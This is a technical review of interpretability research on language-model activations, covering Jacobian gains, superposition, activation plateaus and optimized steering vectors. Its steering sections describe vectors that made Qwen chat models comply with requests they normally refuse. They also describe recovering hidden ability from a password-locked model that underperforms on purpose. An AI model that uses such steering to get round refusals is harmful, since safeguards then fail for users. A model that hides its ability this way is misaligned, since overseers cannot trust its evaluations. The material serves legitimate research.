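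Suppose 100,000 features of equal weight point in random directions in 4,096 dimensions. A push of length 1 along one feature produces a term of 1 from that feature and small terms from all the others. At $p = 2$, the small terms total about 24, and a random push also produces a total of about 24, so pushing along a feature has only slightly more effect than pushing in a random direction. The small terms total only 0.6 at $p = 3$ and 0.02 at $p = 4$, so the feature's own term dominates for a push along any of the 100,000 features.

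An exponent above 2 can only describe pushes of a certain length, because for very short pushes a smooth model follows the linear account, in which the squared response is a quadratic form (unless the gains are exactly zero). The argument also concerns a single activation. If the Jacobian changes enough from prompt to prompt, a quadratic form could favour a different few dozen features on each prompt, and together these could outnumber the dimensions. An exponent above 2 is necessary if the model must be able to respond to any of a large number of features at the same activation.

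### How large a gap the exponent can explain

For perpendicular features with equal weights $w$, it is easy to calculate how much longer a spread-out push must be. A push of length $L$ spread evenly over $n$ features has components $L/\sqrt{n}$, so its total is

$$n\, w \left(\frac{L}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{p} = w\, L^p\, n^{1 - p/2}$$

A push of length $L_1$ along one feature has the total $w L_1^p$. The two have the same effect when

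$$\frac{L}{L_1} = n^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

| Exponent $p$ | Extra length needed, 2 features | Extra length needed, 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none |
| 2.3 | 1.05 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 1.12 times | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 1.19 times | 5.6 times |
| No limit (hard thresholds) | 1.41 times | 32 times |

In language models, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found exponents of about 2.3 for contrastive directions. With that exponent, the response model implies that a push spread over 1,000 features needs only 1.6 times the length of a push along one feature to have the same effect. Their roughly 70-fold spread in KL sensitivity would correspond to a factor of about 8 in length, if KL grew with the square of the length as it does for small pushes. The exponent would account for a factor of 1.6, leaving a factor of about 5. The only other source of differences in the response model is the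 weights, so unequal gains would have to explain much of the spread.

Superposition further reduces the exponent's contribution. With the 100,000 overlapping features of the earlier example, a random push would need to be only about 5% longer than a feature push to have the same effect at $p = 2.3$, and 38% longer at $p = 3$, because even a push along one feature gets much of its effect from small overlaps with all the others.

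These calculations extrapolate a long way. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted $p$ to mixtures of two directions, where an exponent of 2.3 changes the length by about 5%. The same exponent may not describe a mixture of 1,000. The calculations also assume that features are perpendicular and equally weighted, which is not true of a language model's features.

### A toy network with known features

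Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked their method on a small network whose features they did know. The network comes from *A tale of three theories* (Vaintrob, 2026). Its task is to clean up a noisy list of numbers in which two entries should be 1 and all the others 0. Each entry is one feature, so the feature directions are the coordinate axes of the input. The list has more entries than the network has hidden neurons, so the network has to process its features in superposition.

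Vaintrob chose $\tanh^3$ as the function each hidden neuron applies to its input, mainly because it simplifies the theory. It also acts as a soft threshold. An input of 1 gives an output of 0.44, while an input of 0.1 gives 0.001, so reducing the input tenfold reduces the output about 450-fold. When Vaintrob trained the network, its weights clustered around zero, a positive value and a negative value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not train their network this way, but drew its weights at random from −1, 0 and 1 and tuned the overall scales and the share of nonzero weights. Their network can therefore test whether the method detects error correction known to be present, but not whether training would produce it.

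With 1,024 hidden neurons and four to sixteen times as many features, the method gave exponents between 3 and 3.4 along the true features. As the researchers rotated the test directions away from the features, the exponent fell steadily to 2, the value for random directions. At a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, it was between 2.3 and 2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that the 2.3 they found in language models may understate the true exponent, because contrastive directions probably match the model's features only roughly. Even with an exponent of 3.4, a push spread over 1,000 features would need to be only about four times as long as a push along one feature to have the same effect.

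In the same network, extrapolating from pairs of features overestimated how long a random push must be. In the version with 8,192 features, the chosen level of response took a push of length 4.1 to 4.3 along one feature, 4.7 along an even mixture of two, and 5.9 in a random direction. The result for pairs implies an exponent of about 2.9. If that exponent held for a random mixture of all 8,192 features, a random push would have to be about 3.5 times as long as a push along one feature, but it was 1.4 times as long.

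The design of the network suggests why. Each hidden neuron takes input from about a tenth of the features, so a push along one feature reaches about a tenth of the neurons at full strength. A random push reaches all of them at about a third of full strength. Because the soft threshold acts on neurons, what matters is that a random push is spread over ten times as many neurons as a feature push, rather than the thousands of times that the count of features would suggest. With $n = 10$ and $p = 3$, the formula gives a ratio of 1.5, close to the measured one. If language models also apply their thresholds to neurons that each combine many features, the extrapolated figures above are too high, and unequal gains matter even more. The toy network is a loose guide, however, because the pushes in this test were more than four times the size of a feature that is present.

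### Three meanings of "few important directions"

With thresholds and superposition in the picture, the three possible meanings of "a few important directions" make different predictions:

| Meaning | Strong directions on another prompt | Strong directions over all prompts | If only the 50 strongest dimensions for one prompt remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed small subspace | The same ones | About 50 | The model works on every prompt |
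| A steep decline in gains | Could be the same or different | Depends on the cutoff | Depends on the steepness and on the prompt |
| A large set used sparsely | Mostly different ones | Possibly tens of thousands | The model may work on that prompt but fails on others |

A large set of features does not fit well in a small fixed subspace, because features interfere more when they share fewer dimensions. By the formula of Li and colleagues, 10 features present in 50 dimensions would typically interfere by 0.45, well above the 0.3 threshold and almost half the size of a real signal. A model that used only 50 dimensions could have only a few features present at a time, or would need something other than a simple threshold to tell them apart. If the features were spread over all 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, an arbitrary 50-dimensional subspace would contain only about 1.4% of each feature's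 squared length, so keeping only that subspace would remove most of every feature.

A steep decline at one activation is compatible with either of the others, so the exponent does not determine which holds. A fixed subspace can contain features with soft thresholds, and a large set of features can have very unequal weights.

A small count may also be misleading. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a measure of a network's effective number of features that gives less weight to those that are rarely or only weakly active. In its example, a network with 1,000 interpretable features might have only 50 effective ones. That number describes how much of the network's capacity the features use on average, not the size of a fixed subspace, so it doesn't mean that the other 950 could be removed.

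### The curved-surface alternative

Later layers might also suppress random pushes without any thresholds on individual features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise the possibility that real activations lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that the network pulls activations back when they stray from it. A random push in thousands of dimensions points almost entirely off such a surface, so later layers would undo most of it. They would not correct a push along the surface, because it leads to another natural activation. On this account, the directions that matter depend on the starting activation, and no direction has to matter at every activation.

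Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for a version of this idea in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They describe the activation space as a cluster of basins, regions towards which the layers draw nearby activations. In versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared real activations with synthetic ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Real activations generally grow longer as they pass through the layers, but the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. Layers can only add to the residual stream, so the synthetic activations must have shrunk because the layers added vectors pointing against them. After further layers the synthetic activations grew at nearly the normal rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as a return to the regions where real activations lie.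 At the best layer of each model, ranking by growth alone placed a real activation above a synthetic one at least 96% of the time.

These results show that covariance does not fully describe where real activations lie, which counts against explanations based only on a fixed high-variance subspace. They do not decide between basins and feature thresholds, because both accounts predict that the synthetic activations shrink. Thresholds predict this because a random draw from a normal distribution is likely to contain a little of very many features, and thresholds would suppress such a mixture.

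The two accounts also overlap. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that sparse features already confine activations to a kind of surface. Each combination of $k$ features spans a flat, $k$-dimensional piece, and the pieces meet where a feature's strength falls to zero. At any given activation, the directions along the surface are the features present there. With 50 features present in 4,096 dimensions, a random push would have only about 1.2% of its squared length along the surface. Some features do curve, such as the circle on which models place the days of the week. The paper tested both kinds of feature in a toy network trained on two tasks at once. Keeping only the part of each activation along the surface preserved a task that used flat features but reduced modular addition, which used circles, to chance. Keeping only the remainder had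 the opposite effect.

Mackey and colleagues also prove that, under mild technical conditions, a network's derivatives in directions off the surface can change without affecting its behaviour on real inputs. They demonstrated this by training a small add-on that erased concepts from a readout based on the average Jacobian without changing the model's outputs. A model can therefore perform well on real text without suppressing pushes off the surface. A curved-surface account needs another reason for the pull toward the surface. Interference may be that reason, because it moves activations slightly off course on every input.

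The threshold and surface accounts make different predictions about mixtures of directions and about activations that are far apart. A smooth surface is nearly flat close to an activation, so a mixture of two directions along the surface also lies along it. The surface alone therefore doesn't explain why two features would have more effect separately than when mixed, which is what an exponent above 2 means, although longer pushes could leave the surface and change this. Thresholds on fixed features also predict that the same directions will have unusually large effects at activations far apart, such as those from English prose and from computer code. If the surface determines which directions matter, those directions should change as the surface bends.

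## Measured sensitivities and searches for influential directions

Unequal gains would explain why random pushes are weak, but how unequal the gains are in a trained model has to be measured. For activations of 4,096 numbers, a Jacobian has almost 17 million entries, few enough to compute in full, and several groups have done so for open language models. Comparing the strong axes in these measurements across prompts also helps show whether one small subspace matters for all of them. The Jacobian may not describe the effects of longer pushes, so researchers have used optimization to search for directions that are influential at those lengths.

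### How steeply the gains fall

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They then multiplied the layers' Jacobians together, which gives the response at the end of the model to a push at its start. To summarize the singular values of the product they used its effective rank:

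$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if all gains are equal, and 1 if a single axis has all the gain. It was 6.7 out of 4,096 dimensions in Llama, 5.9 out of 2,560 in Gemma and about 42 out of 4,096 in OLMo. It depends heavily on how many layers remain after the push, and was about 436 for a push just before Llama's last layer.

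Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that of Llama's 4,096 input directions "only about seven survive end-to-end". But effective rank measures how concentrated the squared gain is, and one very strong axis can lower it a great deal without weakening any other. Three invented sets of gains show the difference:

| Gains of the 4,096 axes | Effective rank | Axes with a gain of at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
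| All 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 40 of 10 and 4,056 of 0.1 | 44 | 40 |
| One of 140 and 4,095 of 1 | 6.7 | 4,096 |

The last row has the same effective rank as Llama, yet a push along any of its axes is at least as long at the end of the model as it was at the start. The measured values therefore show that a handful of axes account for most of the squared gain, but we can't tell from them how weak the other axes are, or therefore how many directions the model could do without.

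Training produces much of this concentration. OLMo's effective rank was about 326 before training and fell to roughly an eighth of that. Llama's layers do not line up as they did in the earlier calculation, where every layer stretched the same directions and small differences between them could compound over 24 layers. Fernando and Guitchounts compared the 64 directions in which each layer responds most with the 64 to which the next layer is most sensitive. On average, the two sets overlapped no more than random sets would.

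They traced the concentration instead to a property called non-normality, which means that a layer can be sensitive to a push along one direction and produce the amplified response along another. They removed this property from each layer's Jacobian but kept the eigenvalues, which determine how a push would grow if the same layer acted on it repeatedly. Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. When they replaced the removed part with random numbers of the same overall size, the effective rank rose to 216. So the concentration depends on the direction of the trained layers' response to a push as well as on how strongly they amplify it.

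Fernando and Guitchounts simplified these Jacobians by running each layer on one token with no others to attend to, so their results omit any effect of a push on later tokens or on what the model attends to. In the test of non-normality, they also averaged the Jacobians over the 1,000 passages before multiplying them. The unmodified product in that test had an effective rank of 7.1, which is so close to the main result of 6.7 that the main result probably comes from averages too.

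The *FishBack* measurements in GPT-2 small provide more information about weak axes. The measured KL spans more than six orders of magnitude, which corresponds to a factor of more than 1,000 in gain. A random push would hide most of this range because it has a small component along the strong axes.

*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) tested what the weaker directions contribute. The researchers averaged the Jacobian of Gemma-2-2B from layer 12 to the last layer over 1,000 prompts, each cut to 64 tokens, and found that its singular values fall rapidly. They called the 1,536 directions with the largest gains "live" and the other 768 "quiet". They hoped that SAEs trained on the live part alone would learn more meaningful latents. As a first check, they trained simple classifiers directly on the activations. Moving the boundary between live and quiet directions made little difference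 to the classifiers' performance, and discarding the quiet part often improved it.

When Noroozi and colleagues deleted the quiet part of the activations and let the model continue, the model's own predictions got worse. On a scale where 0% is the loss with the whole activation zeroed and 100% is the intact model's loss, the model scored 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. Even a small shortfall on this scale can matter, because zeroing the whole activation is extremely destructive. If zeroing raised the loss by 8 nats (units of natural logarithm), a 5% shortfall would be 0.4 nats per token, enough to cut the probability of the correct token by about a third.

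A model that used only 50 dimensions would lose nothing from removing the 768 least sensitive ones. But deletion removes the activation's entire component along a direction, so deleting a low-gain direction can matter if that component is large. The loss therefore does not prove that the model is sensitive to small pushes along the deleted directions.

A direction that Noroozi and colleagues call "quiet" can have a tiny average gain and still carry a push to the end of the model at nearly full length. Their average covers the effect of a push on its own position and on every later one, but the residual stream copies the push to later layers only at its own position. If all such pairs of positions in a 64-token prompt count equally, only 3% of them pair a position with itself. Noroozi and colleagues also caution that a quiet direction may matter in particular contexts or at intermediate layers.

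### One prompt's Jacobian and the average over prompts

An average Jacobian can differ greatly from the individual Jacobians. Suppose two axes have gains of 10 and 0.1 on half of all prompts, and the gains are swapped on the other half. Every prompt has one strong axis and one weak one, but in the average both have a gain of 5.05. Ostrow and colleagues prove a larger version of this result for matrices whose singular values fall exponentially and are assigned to a shared set of axes in a new random order each time. The average of many such matrices has equal singular values.

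Averaging over prompts can also hide a direction's effect. If a push along a direction has a gain of 10 on every prompt but moves the output one way on half of them and the opposite way on the rest, its average gain is zero. A direction with a gain of 10 on one prompt out of 768 and none on the others has an average gain of only 0.013.

Ostrow and colleagues computed Jacobians for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model they computed 768, one at each of eight positions in 96 prompts, which included encyclopedia articles in six languages, computer code, recipes, poems and contracts. Each Jacobian describes how a small change to the middle layer's activation affects the last layer's activation one token later. They fitted power laws to the singular values. In a power law, the singular value falls by the same factor each time the rank doubles, so there is no cutoff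 between important and unimportant directions.

A push at one token can reach the next token only through attention, so these Jacobians leave out the direct copy that the residual stream carries forward at the same position. Their weak directions can therefore have gains close to zero, where a same-position Jacobian would have gains near 1. The measured decline in gain is real, but it would probably be less steep for the effect of a push on its own token.

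In all four models, the average Jacobian differed visibly from the individual Jacobians in its 100 largest singular values and in the space that the corresponding directions span. If every prompt had the same 100 strongest directions, the average would normally have them too, so this difference is evidence against a fixed 100-dimensional subspace. It is weaker evidence against a smaller one, because prompts could share a few dozen directions while the rest vary.

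Ostrow and colleagues also looked for directions that stay influential. They write the gain of the averaged Jacobian $\bar J$ along a direction $v$ as a product:

$$\|\bar J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the response. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the responses agree across later token positions ($\rho_\tau$) and across prompts ($\rho_c$). A low average gain can come from a weak response or from a strong response whose direction varies across positions or prompts.

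They then took the 50 leading directions of a Jacobian averaged over 512 Wikipedia articles and calculated responses to them on other kinds of English text: news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. These directions produced larger and more consistent responses than random ones in all four models, so the sensitive directions are not entirely different for each prompt. Both advantages fell steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth, most steeply in the largest model, Qwen3-14B. All the test prompts were English prose or verse, so the result doesn't show whether the same directions also have large effects in code or Chinese.

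Golden found even greater concentration for single prompts. His matrices show how the model reaches one prediction, but not how its output would respond to a push. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few singular vectors dominated, and many decoded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". The matrices differ for every input. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because a matrix that reproduces the model's prediction must have an output that points towards the predicted word. The finding is best read as a small set of directions for each prompt, which other prompts may not share.

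Together, the measurements suggest that prompts share some of their strong directions, rather than that one subspace accounts for all of the sensitivity on every prompt. One could test this by averaging $J^\top J$ over many prompts. Averaging $J$ instead could cancel out a direction that is strong on every prompt but whose effect on the output changes sign. If the average of $J^\top J$ had 50 large eigenvalues and the rest were close to zero, that would be clear evidence of a fixed small subspace.

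### Derivatives along differences between real activations

Strong axes matter for steering only if the vectors that researchers use overlap with them. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) studied an early version of this overlap question in GPT-2. They computed the gradient of the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct next token) with respect to an activation. The dot product of this gradient with a direction is the directional derivative, the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves slightly in that direction.

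From layer 3 onwards, directional derivatives were larger on average along differences between real activations than along isotropic random directions or random directions with a matched covariance. Some of the weakness of random pushes must therefore come from lower gains and not only from thresholds, because a tiny push would fall below every threshold in any of these directions.

The advantage over covariance-matched directions is harder to interpret. At a given activation, the mean squared derivative over a set of pushes that average to zero depends only on the pushes' covariance:

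$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g \cdot v)^2\right] = g^\top C\, g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $C$ is the covariance of the pushes $v$. If real and artificial differences have the same covariance, their mean squared derivatives must be equal, whatever features the real ones contain. An average of absolute values can still differ somewhat. The mean squares can also differ if $g$ depends on the activations in the difference, or if each push is rescaled to the same length. Rescaling could matter a lot, because a few activations in transformers are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and can dominate the covariance. The result is good evidence that real differences point along sensitive directions, but weaker evidence that anything beyond covariance is responsible.

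Olmo and colleagues also compared the length of random perturbations with their effect on the loss and found only a weak correlation. The gradient predicted the effect better, especially for small perturbations and in later layers. At a fixed length, the effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude with direction. Because the loss is a single score, its response could vary this much even if every axis of the full Jacobian had the same gain, so the range doesn't prove that some directions are special. Among 1,000 random directions, a few will be almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient, and the weakest will typically have about a thousandth of the usual effect.

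### Searching for directions with long pushes

Steering vectors are often too long for derivatives to describe, and a direction that is unremarkable at first may have a large effect once the push crosses a threshold. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, therefore search for influential vectors at a chosen length. They add a vector $\theta$ of length $R$ to the residual stream at an early layer and adjust it by gradient ascent to change a later layer as much as possible:

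$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R}\ \sum_i \left(\sum_t \left\|Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0)\right\|^p\right)^{1/q}$$

$Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the later activation on prompt $i$ at token $t$ with the vector added, and $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the activation without it. A larger $p$ favours vectors that cause big changes at a few tokens. The objective doesn't specify a behaviour or desired output, and the search needs only one prompt. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and the search can require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

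For very short pushes this is the same problem as finding the strongest axis of a Jacobian. With $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, the objective becomes

$$\sum_{i,t} \|J_{i,t}\,\theta\|^2 = \theta^\top \left(\sum_{i,t} J_{i,t}^\top J_{i,t}\right) \theta$$

The best $\theta$ is then the leading eigenvector of the matrix in brackets. With one prompt and one token, this $\theta$ is the top singular vector of a single Jacobian. With a larger $R$, the search depends on the model's actual response, including any thresholds the push crosses.

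In the discussion below the post, Mack reported trying the first few eigenvectors of the objective's second-derivative matrix in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters and finding no interesting effect at any length. At zero push, that matrix is twice the matrix in brackets, so the output is most sensitive to tiny pushes along these eigenvectors. This was an informal check on one prompt, but it suggests that the top singular vectors may not be the best steering vectors.

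The full search did better. Mack and Turner trained 32 perpendicular vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using one prompt that the model normally refuses to answer. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal, but two made the model answer as if the question were about a game, and two made it comply. One of the game vectors also worked on new questions. When asked how to tame a cat, the model explained how to do it in Minecraft. The same vector made the model give wrong instructions for taming a wolf in the game, which it could describe correctly without the vector.

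Random vectors of the same length usually reworded the original answer or changed nothing. Mack and Turner describe this as a subjective impression and give no count. They also report that, for most prompts, optimized vectors of some intermediate length produced fluent but different text, and that no such length existed for random vectors.

A search for large effects is designed to find them, so finding vectors stronger than random ones proves little. Even a square matrix of independent random numbers has a top singular value about twice the typical gain of a random push. It is more informative to measure how far a vector exceeds such a baseline and to test whether it works on prompts that weren't used in the search. The Minecraft vector does work on such prompts, at least in informal tests. A commenter on the post also objected that the search can leave the region where real activations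 lie. Its vectors may then show how someone can make the network behave, but not how it works on ordinary text.

### From single vectors to a model of the response

In a sequel, *Deep Causal Transcoding* (Mack and Turner, 2024), the search for single vectors becomes an attempt to approximate the whole response. Let $\Delta(R\theta)$ be the change in a later layer when a vector of length $R$ and direction $\theta$ is added at an earlier one, averaged over tokens and prompts. The method approximates it with a small network:

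$$\Delta(R\theta) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\, \sigma(v_\ell \cdot \theta)\, u_\ell$$

Each term in the approximation detects one input direction $v_\ell$, applies a function $\sigma$ and writes along one output direction $u_\ell$, with strength $\alpha_\ell$. If $\sigma$ is linear and the directions are perpendicular, the best approximation is the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian. A quadratic $\sigma$ uses second derivatives, and an exponential one uses derivatives of every order. To fit the exponential version, the algorithm starts each round by making the $v_\ell$ perpendicular, so that they do not all converge on the same direction. It then replaces each $v_\ell$ with the direction that most increases the response along $u_\ell$. The algorithm takes about ten rounds and can learn 512 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model in about 30 seconds on one processor.

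The post compares the versions on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, adding vectors at layer 10 and measuring their effect at layer 20. Each version learned 512 vectors from 2 to 16 requests that the model normally refuses. The score was how far the best vector shifted the first word of the answer from "Sorry" towards "Sure" on 100 new requests. Exponential vectors scored highest, followed by quadratic ones, and the exact singular vectors of the Jacobian scored lowest.

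*Deep Causal Transcoding* attributes the poor result of the singular vectors to their being perpendicular, which the model's features need not be. Suppose, for example, that a model has two features of equal strength whose input directions are 60 degrees apart and whose output directions are perpendicular. The top singular vector lies halfway between the two input directions, with a gain of 1.22, and activates both features at 87% strength. A push along either feature's input direction has a gain of only 1.12. The singular vectors correctly show where a tiny push has the most effect, but each mixes the two features, so steering along one would produce a blend of two behaviours.

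The results for the approximate Jacobian support this interpretation less clearly. A version that first compressed the response to 32 random dimensions generalized better than the exact Jacobian, although its vectors were also perpendicular. *Deep Causal Transcoding* takes this as further evidence against exact orthogonality, but the random compression could equally have helped by discarding unhelpful detail about the training prompts.

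The vectors can also reveal abilities that a model normally does not show. One test used a version of Deepseek-Math-7B that performed poorly on mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the best of many candidate vectors raised the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden performance.

### More than 800 directions for one behaviour

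*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, 2024) is the strongest challenge to the claim that only a few directions are influential. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner started with a vector found in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat using Mack and Turner's method, which they added at layer 8 and whose effect they measured at layer 16. They then searched for vectors with a similar effect that were orthogonal to it and to one another. They found over 800 that make the model write code, even on prompts unrelated to programming. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so these vectors span more than a third of them.

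The vectors cannot all lie in a small subspace because they are perpendicular. A 50-dimensional subspace contains at most 50 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are 800 such vectors, on average at most 6.25% of their squared length can lie in that subspace.

The result is also hard to square with a purely linear response. For any Jacobian, the squared gains of perpendicular unit vectors add up to no more than the sum of all the squared singular values:

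$$\sum_{i=1}^{800} \|J v_i\|^2 \le \sum_{j=1}^{2048} \sigma_j^2$$

However unequal their gains are, the 800 vectors therefore have a mean squared gain at most $2048/800 = 2.56$ times that of a random push, so their root-mean-square gain is at most 1.6 times as large. If the 800 vectors reliably produce code where random vectors of the same length do not, then either this difference in gain is enough to explain it or the response is not linear. Thresholds could make the response nonlinear. In the response model with an exponent, a large set of directions can all be much stronger than random mixtures at one activation only if the exponent is above 2.

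*Deep Causal Transcoding* offers another explanation, compatible with thresholds, which is that a model may have many features for what people regard as one concept. For example, code in different languages, requests for a program and the layout of a code block might each have their own direction, and any of these could lead the model to write code. The post reports more than 200 linearly independent directions in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat that make the model treat a request as harmless, but describes the question of multiple features as unsettled.

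Optimization may also be part of the reason there are so many vectors. Each of the 800 was found by searching for the same downstream effect, and a search with 2,048 adjustable numbers can combine small influences that never occur together on real text. The vectors would then be different ways to produce the same internal state, few of which the model uses. Either way, this model has many perpendicular directions that change the output, although a random draw is very unlikely to land close to one.

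## What happens as a push grows: flat regions and sudden change

A Jacobian describes a model's response only to small pushes, so researchers use a sweep to study larger ones. They push an activation along one direction by increasing amounts, run the rest of the model each time, and plot the change in output against the size of the push. In trained language models, the curve is often flat at first, then steep, then flat again. If the response were linear at every length, the change in a late layer would grow in a straight line. Researchers call the flat region around the starting activation an activation plateau.

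### How to run a sweep

The simplest sweep adds larger and larger multiples of a vector to the activation. Rotating the activation instead keeps its length fixed. A 40-degree rotation moves the activation by 68% of its length, and a 90-degree rotation leaves it with no component along its original direction. Researchers can also move in small steps from one activation to another, where the model produces both on real text.

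*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a proposal for a student thesis, defines the plateau of an activation as the connected region around it in which the output stays within a distance $r$ of its original value. A larger $r$ gives a larger plateau. Every continuous network has such regions, even before training, so the important questions are whether they are unusually wide and whether they end abruptly.

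Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure the width of a flat region as a plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the change in a late layer exceeds a threshold. They first tried one threshold for all directions but abandoned it because the least sensitive directions never reached it and the most sensitive ones crossed it at very small angles.

### Flat curves with other causes

KL divergence grows with the square of a small push, so its curve starts flat even if the model responds linearly. A flat start therefore does not always indicate a plateau. Researchers need a comparison to show that the curve is flatter than it would be without a plateau.

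Converting scores to probabilities can also produce the whole flat, steep, flat shape without any plateau inside the model. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a growing push steadily changes the difference between their scores from −6 to 6. The second token's probability starts at 0.2% and is only 4.7% a quarter of the way through, but it reaches 50% at the midpoint and 95% at three quarters. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve in a simplified model whose scores change linearly with the push. In eleven real language models, the share of steered texts that contained the concept mostly followed such a curve. An S-shaped curve in a model's behaviour is therefore weak evidence for a plateau inside it.

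The second flat part can have its own cause when a sweep keeps adding a longer vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the scores after steering as

$$y(\alpha) = \text{LN}\left(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\right) W^\top$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ the steering vector, $R(\alpha)$ everything that later layers add or remove in response, $\text{LN}$ the final normalization and $W$ the unembedding. Each layer normalizes its input, so $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded while $\alpha v$ grows without limit and eventually outweighs $h$ and $R(\alpha)$. If the researcher adds the vector at every token position, the scores approach $\text{LN}(v)W^\top$, which does not depend on the prompt, and the output stops changing as $\alpha$ grows.

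The experiments that give the strongest evidence for plateaus avoid these problems. They measure distance in a late layer, before the model computes any probabilities. They also rotate the activation or move it along a path between real activations, so it never becomes extremely long.

### Plateaus around GPT-2's activations

Heimersheim and Mendel ran sweeps on GPT-2 small with 10-token passages of web text, pushing the last token's activation just before the second layer. They measured the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions, and how far the activation moved in a late layer. The sweeps started from either real activations or synthetic ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Each push went towards a separately drawn synthetic activation, so its direction was random but reflected the covariance of real activations.

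The KL divergence barely changed until a real activation had been rotated by about 40 degrees, but it started rising immediately for a synthetic one. The squared growth of KL applies equally to both, and the directions came from the same distribution, so the difference must come from the starting point. Heimersheim and Mendel mapped the output across a plane through three real activations and found a flat area around each.

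They caution that the result may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations that real text never produces. But the difference remains when the synthetic activations are more realistic. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that activations assembled from SAE latents also lack plateaus like those around real activations.

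### Stable regions emerge during training

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended the work to OLMo and Qwen2 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's activations $A$ and $B$ from two prompts after the first layer, and moved from one to the other in a straight line. At 50 points along the way they measured the distance

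$$d(\alpha) = \left\| F(A) - F\!\left(A + \alpha(B - A)\right) \right\|$$

where $F$ runs the remaining layers on the first prompt and stops before the unembedding. They divided $d(\alpha)$ by its value at $B$, so every curve runs from 0 to 1. A linear response would have a slope of 1 throughout.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as the last word instead of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve stayed flat near both ends and jumped sharply between them. For a second pair, which described a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activations from the first pair lie in separate stable regions, while those from the second pair probably share one.

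They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. In models with random weights, the typical curve was nearly straight. It became steeper in the middle as training progressed, and larger models had steeper curves than smaller ones. The architecture, including the residual stream, is present before training, so it can't produce the plateaus without learned weights.

Steeper typical curves could mean that a model has more regions or that the boundaries between them are sharper. To tell which, Janiak and colleagues mapped planes through three real activations in OLMo-7B at several stages of training. During training, a smooth gradient gradually turned into distinct patches with sharp edges, and in a few maps existing patches appear to split.

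The patches are also much larger than polytopes, the tiny cells that the neurons' thresholds divide the space into. Each neuron responds differently on the two sides of its threshold. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer alone changed sign between two prompts, yet the output usually jumped only once. Most neurons can therefore cross their thresholds without a sudden change in the output.

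It is less clear what distinguishes one region from another. The regions may separate tokens more than meanings, although Janiak and colleagues propose that they follow differences in meaning. When they sorted the pairs of book passages by their steepest slope, pairs with slopes below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with slopes above 10 ended in different tokens. One pair with a slope below 1.2 was a verse fragment ending "And when the" and a sentence fragment ending "how much I am in the", which have little in common except the word "the". After only one layer, an activation probably still mostly reflects its own token.

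Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, but they used rotations and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer because the last one behaves atypically. Either of these differences, or a different version of Gemma, might explain the disagreement.

### Feed-forward blocks flatten the curve

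In 2025, Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that produce plateaus. They took two prompts that differed only in the last token, moved that token's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on the other, and recorded how close each later layer was to its state on either prompt. They illustrated each test with one prompt pair that shows a plateau and one that does not.

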